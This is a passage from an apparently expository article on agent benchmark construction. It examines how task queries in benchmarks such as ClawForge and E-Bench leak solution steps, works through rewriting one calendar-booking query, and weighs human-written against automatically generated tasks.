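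Another model then rewrites the script. The user now withholds reservation numbers and insists on paying with a card that isn't on file, and the database now includes decoys, such as a similar flight with no free seats. This removes some of the leaks. Instead of asking for a profile check, the user falsely claims to be a Platinum member, which gives the agent a reason to check. But the user still asks for the airport list and the direct flights at the same points in the script.

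Keren and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Flash's scores fell from 0.82–0.94 on the original benchmark to 0.28–0.61 on the new tasks. The 0.28 is the share of airline tasks it passed in all three attempts. Its single-attempt scores fell from 0.72–0.94 to 0.34–0.61. Much of the difficulty comes from the user and the decoys. On airline and retail tasks, two agents had success rates 36% to 55% lower after the rewriting, although the reference sequences had not changed. This difficulty tests whether an agent checks what it is told more than whether it can find the steps.

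The researchers checked carefully that the tasks could be solved. A verifier agent attempts each task with a shuffled and partly masked list of the correct calls. In a test on older tasks with known faults, at least 97% of the tasks it passed were valid. The team also read all 15 new tasks that no agent had solved and found no faults. But none of the validity checks they list tests for leaks, and a leaking script would make a task easier for the verifier to solve.

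### ClawForge: difficulty in the starting state

*ClawForge* (Lai, Xia and colleagues, 2026) starts the agent partway through someone else's work. The task board, calendar, email and files already contain half-finished or outdated items, and the agent has to decide what to keep. The benchmark has 362 tasks of 17 types. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the seven models tested, fully completed 45.3% of them. No model passed more than about 17% of the tasks that required replacing something wrong.

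The models differed most on resuming interrupted work, where Opus passed 90% and Kimi K2.5 passed 17%. Lai and colleagues attribute the gap to whether a model inspects what already exists before acting. But in their printed example, the user tells the agent to check the current model, the board and the calendar. This instruction is a leak by the deletion test, and it reveals the step that is supposed to separate the models. The gap may therefore have more to do with following instructions than with inspecting unprompted. The request to leave the existing setup alone has to stay, because duplicates fail the task.

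In a replacement task, the user says that something in the Seattle release setup is wrong, then asks the agent to check whether the next step is stale and replace it. That request gives away most of the diagnosis, but deleting the hint might make the task unfair. Lai and colleagues describe the stale item only as low priority, so an agent might have no other way to recognize it. The developers could put the evidence in the environment, for example as an email announcing that the plan has changed. The user could then ask only that the setup match the current plan.

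ClawForge builds its queries from templates, so a leak in a template could appear in every task made from it, though editing the template would fix them all. The generation process that Lai and colleagues describe doesn't include a check for leaks.

### Repairing a query

The E-Bench calendar request is a good one to repair because it is realistic and mostly clear. Hu Weijie, who works in marketing in Shenzhen, needs an urgent one-hour meeting with three colleagues, plus a room and a group chat. The request describes the colleagues by their department and length of service, then lays out much of the procedure.

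Start by listing the facts that determine the correct outcome, and compare them with the wording.

| Fact | Original wording | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Who attends | Longest-serving full-time staff of two groups in Shenzhen | Keep |
| The earliest hour when all four are free | Scan four schedules and pick the slot | State only the result |
| Which start times count | "in half-hour steps" | Turn into a condition |
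| The time matters more than the room | Implied by the order of the steps | State it |
| Everyone has the meeting in their calendar | Create a schedule entry for each person | State only the result |
| What to do about ties | Nothing | Check the data |

The phrase "in half-hour steps" affects the answer, even though it reads like a procedural instruction. If all four people are free from 10:15, the original request leads to a meeting at 10:30. Without the phrase, the earliest time is 10:15, which E-Bench's exact-match grader would reject.

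The order of the steps also carries information. If the smallest suitable room is busy at the earliest time, the agent could take a larger room or a later slot. In the original query, the steps tell the agent to choose the time before the room. Once the steps are removed, the query has to state explicitly that an earlier time takes priority over a smaller room.

With the procedural phrases removed and these two conditions restored, the main part might read:

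> I'm Hu Weijie from Channel Operations, in the Pengchuang Building in Shenzhen. We have an urgent channel problem, and I need an hour with the two longest-serving people in my group apart from me, and the longest-serving person in Visual Design. Please consider only current full-time staff in Shenzhen. Make it the earliest time from April 21 to 25 when we're all free, between 9:00 and 18:00, starting on the hour or half hour. Get us the smallest ordinary room in my building that seats four and is free then. I'll host. Everyone should get an email and have the meeting in their calendar, with the room and a reminder.

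The meeting's title and the details of the group chat can stay as they were. Most agents would have looked at the calendars without being told to, so the more useful change is removing the calendar entries as a separate task in the query. The agent then has to check whether creating the meeting fills in everyone's calendar.

The next step is to confirm that the task is still solvable. Zheng and colleagues' method would work well here, with several strong models given full database access and asked to solve the reworded task. If one of them books 10:15, the start-time condition isn't clear enough. Someone should also solve the task using only the agent's tools, because Bercovich warns against reference solutions that rely on privileged information. If those tools can't show whether a colleague's calendar contains the meeting, the agent would have to guess, and that fact should go into the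 tool documentation.

Finally, the grader should accept other valid solutions. E-Bench already ignores the order of calls, since it compares only the changes to the database. But the original request also specifies that each calendar entry should have the type "meeting" and a link to the meeting. The new wording mentions neither, so an agent could fail because of a field that the user would never look at. The developers should exclude such fields from grading or document them. They should also search the data for ties, and accept either room if two equally small ones are free. Running the old and new wordings as paired variants would then show whether the leak had helped any agents.

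### Human writers and automated generation

Human-written tasks are expensive. Bercovich reports that some Terminal-Bench tasks took months and well over forty hours of work between author and reviewer. Each MCP-Atlas task took 4.6 hours, which would cost $230 at an assumed $50 an hour, about 90 times the $2.50 for a TASTE task.

For that money, developers get tasks that start from a real need. Most of the first Terminal-Bench tasks were things contributors had once had to do at work. Someone who remembers wanting a result can describe it without consulting a trace, which is probably the best reason to expect fewer leaks from people. Human authors may also know the solution path, as they did for MCP-Atlas, so leaks are still possible. Bercovich adds that experts in a field are good at finding problems with a task but can rarely certify that it is correct, because that takes experience evaluating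 agents.

With automated generation, developers can replace a benchmark as soon as agents have mastered it. Software is also better than human editors at some of the checks. E-Bench's meeting app, for example, has 995 employees, and a human editor is unlikely to compare all their start dates to rule out a tie.

For a benchmark of a few hundred tasks, it seems best to combine the two. Software can build the environment, the reference solution and the grader, and a person can then write or edit the query from a list of required facts, without seeing the trace. At ten minutes each, E-Bench's 323 queries would take about 54 hours, compared with nearly 1,500 hours to write that many tasks at the MCP-Atlas rate. But the person has to make the decisions instead of leaving them to a model. Bercovich has seen tasks get worse when authors used a model to answer a model's review comments. For training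 sets with tens of thousands of queries, it is more realistic to edit a sample and correct the generator's prompt.

Neither Bercovich nor the developers of these three generators measured whether human-written queries leak less. A fair test would give people and a model the same goals and facts, withhold the traces from both, and compare how much of the solution path their queries reveal.
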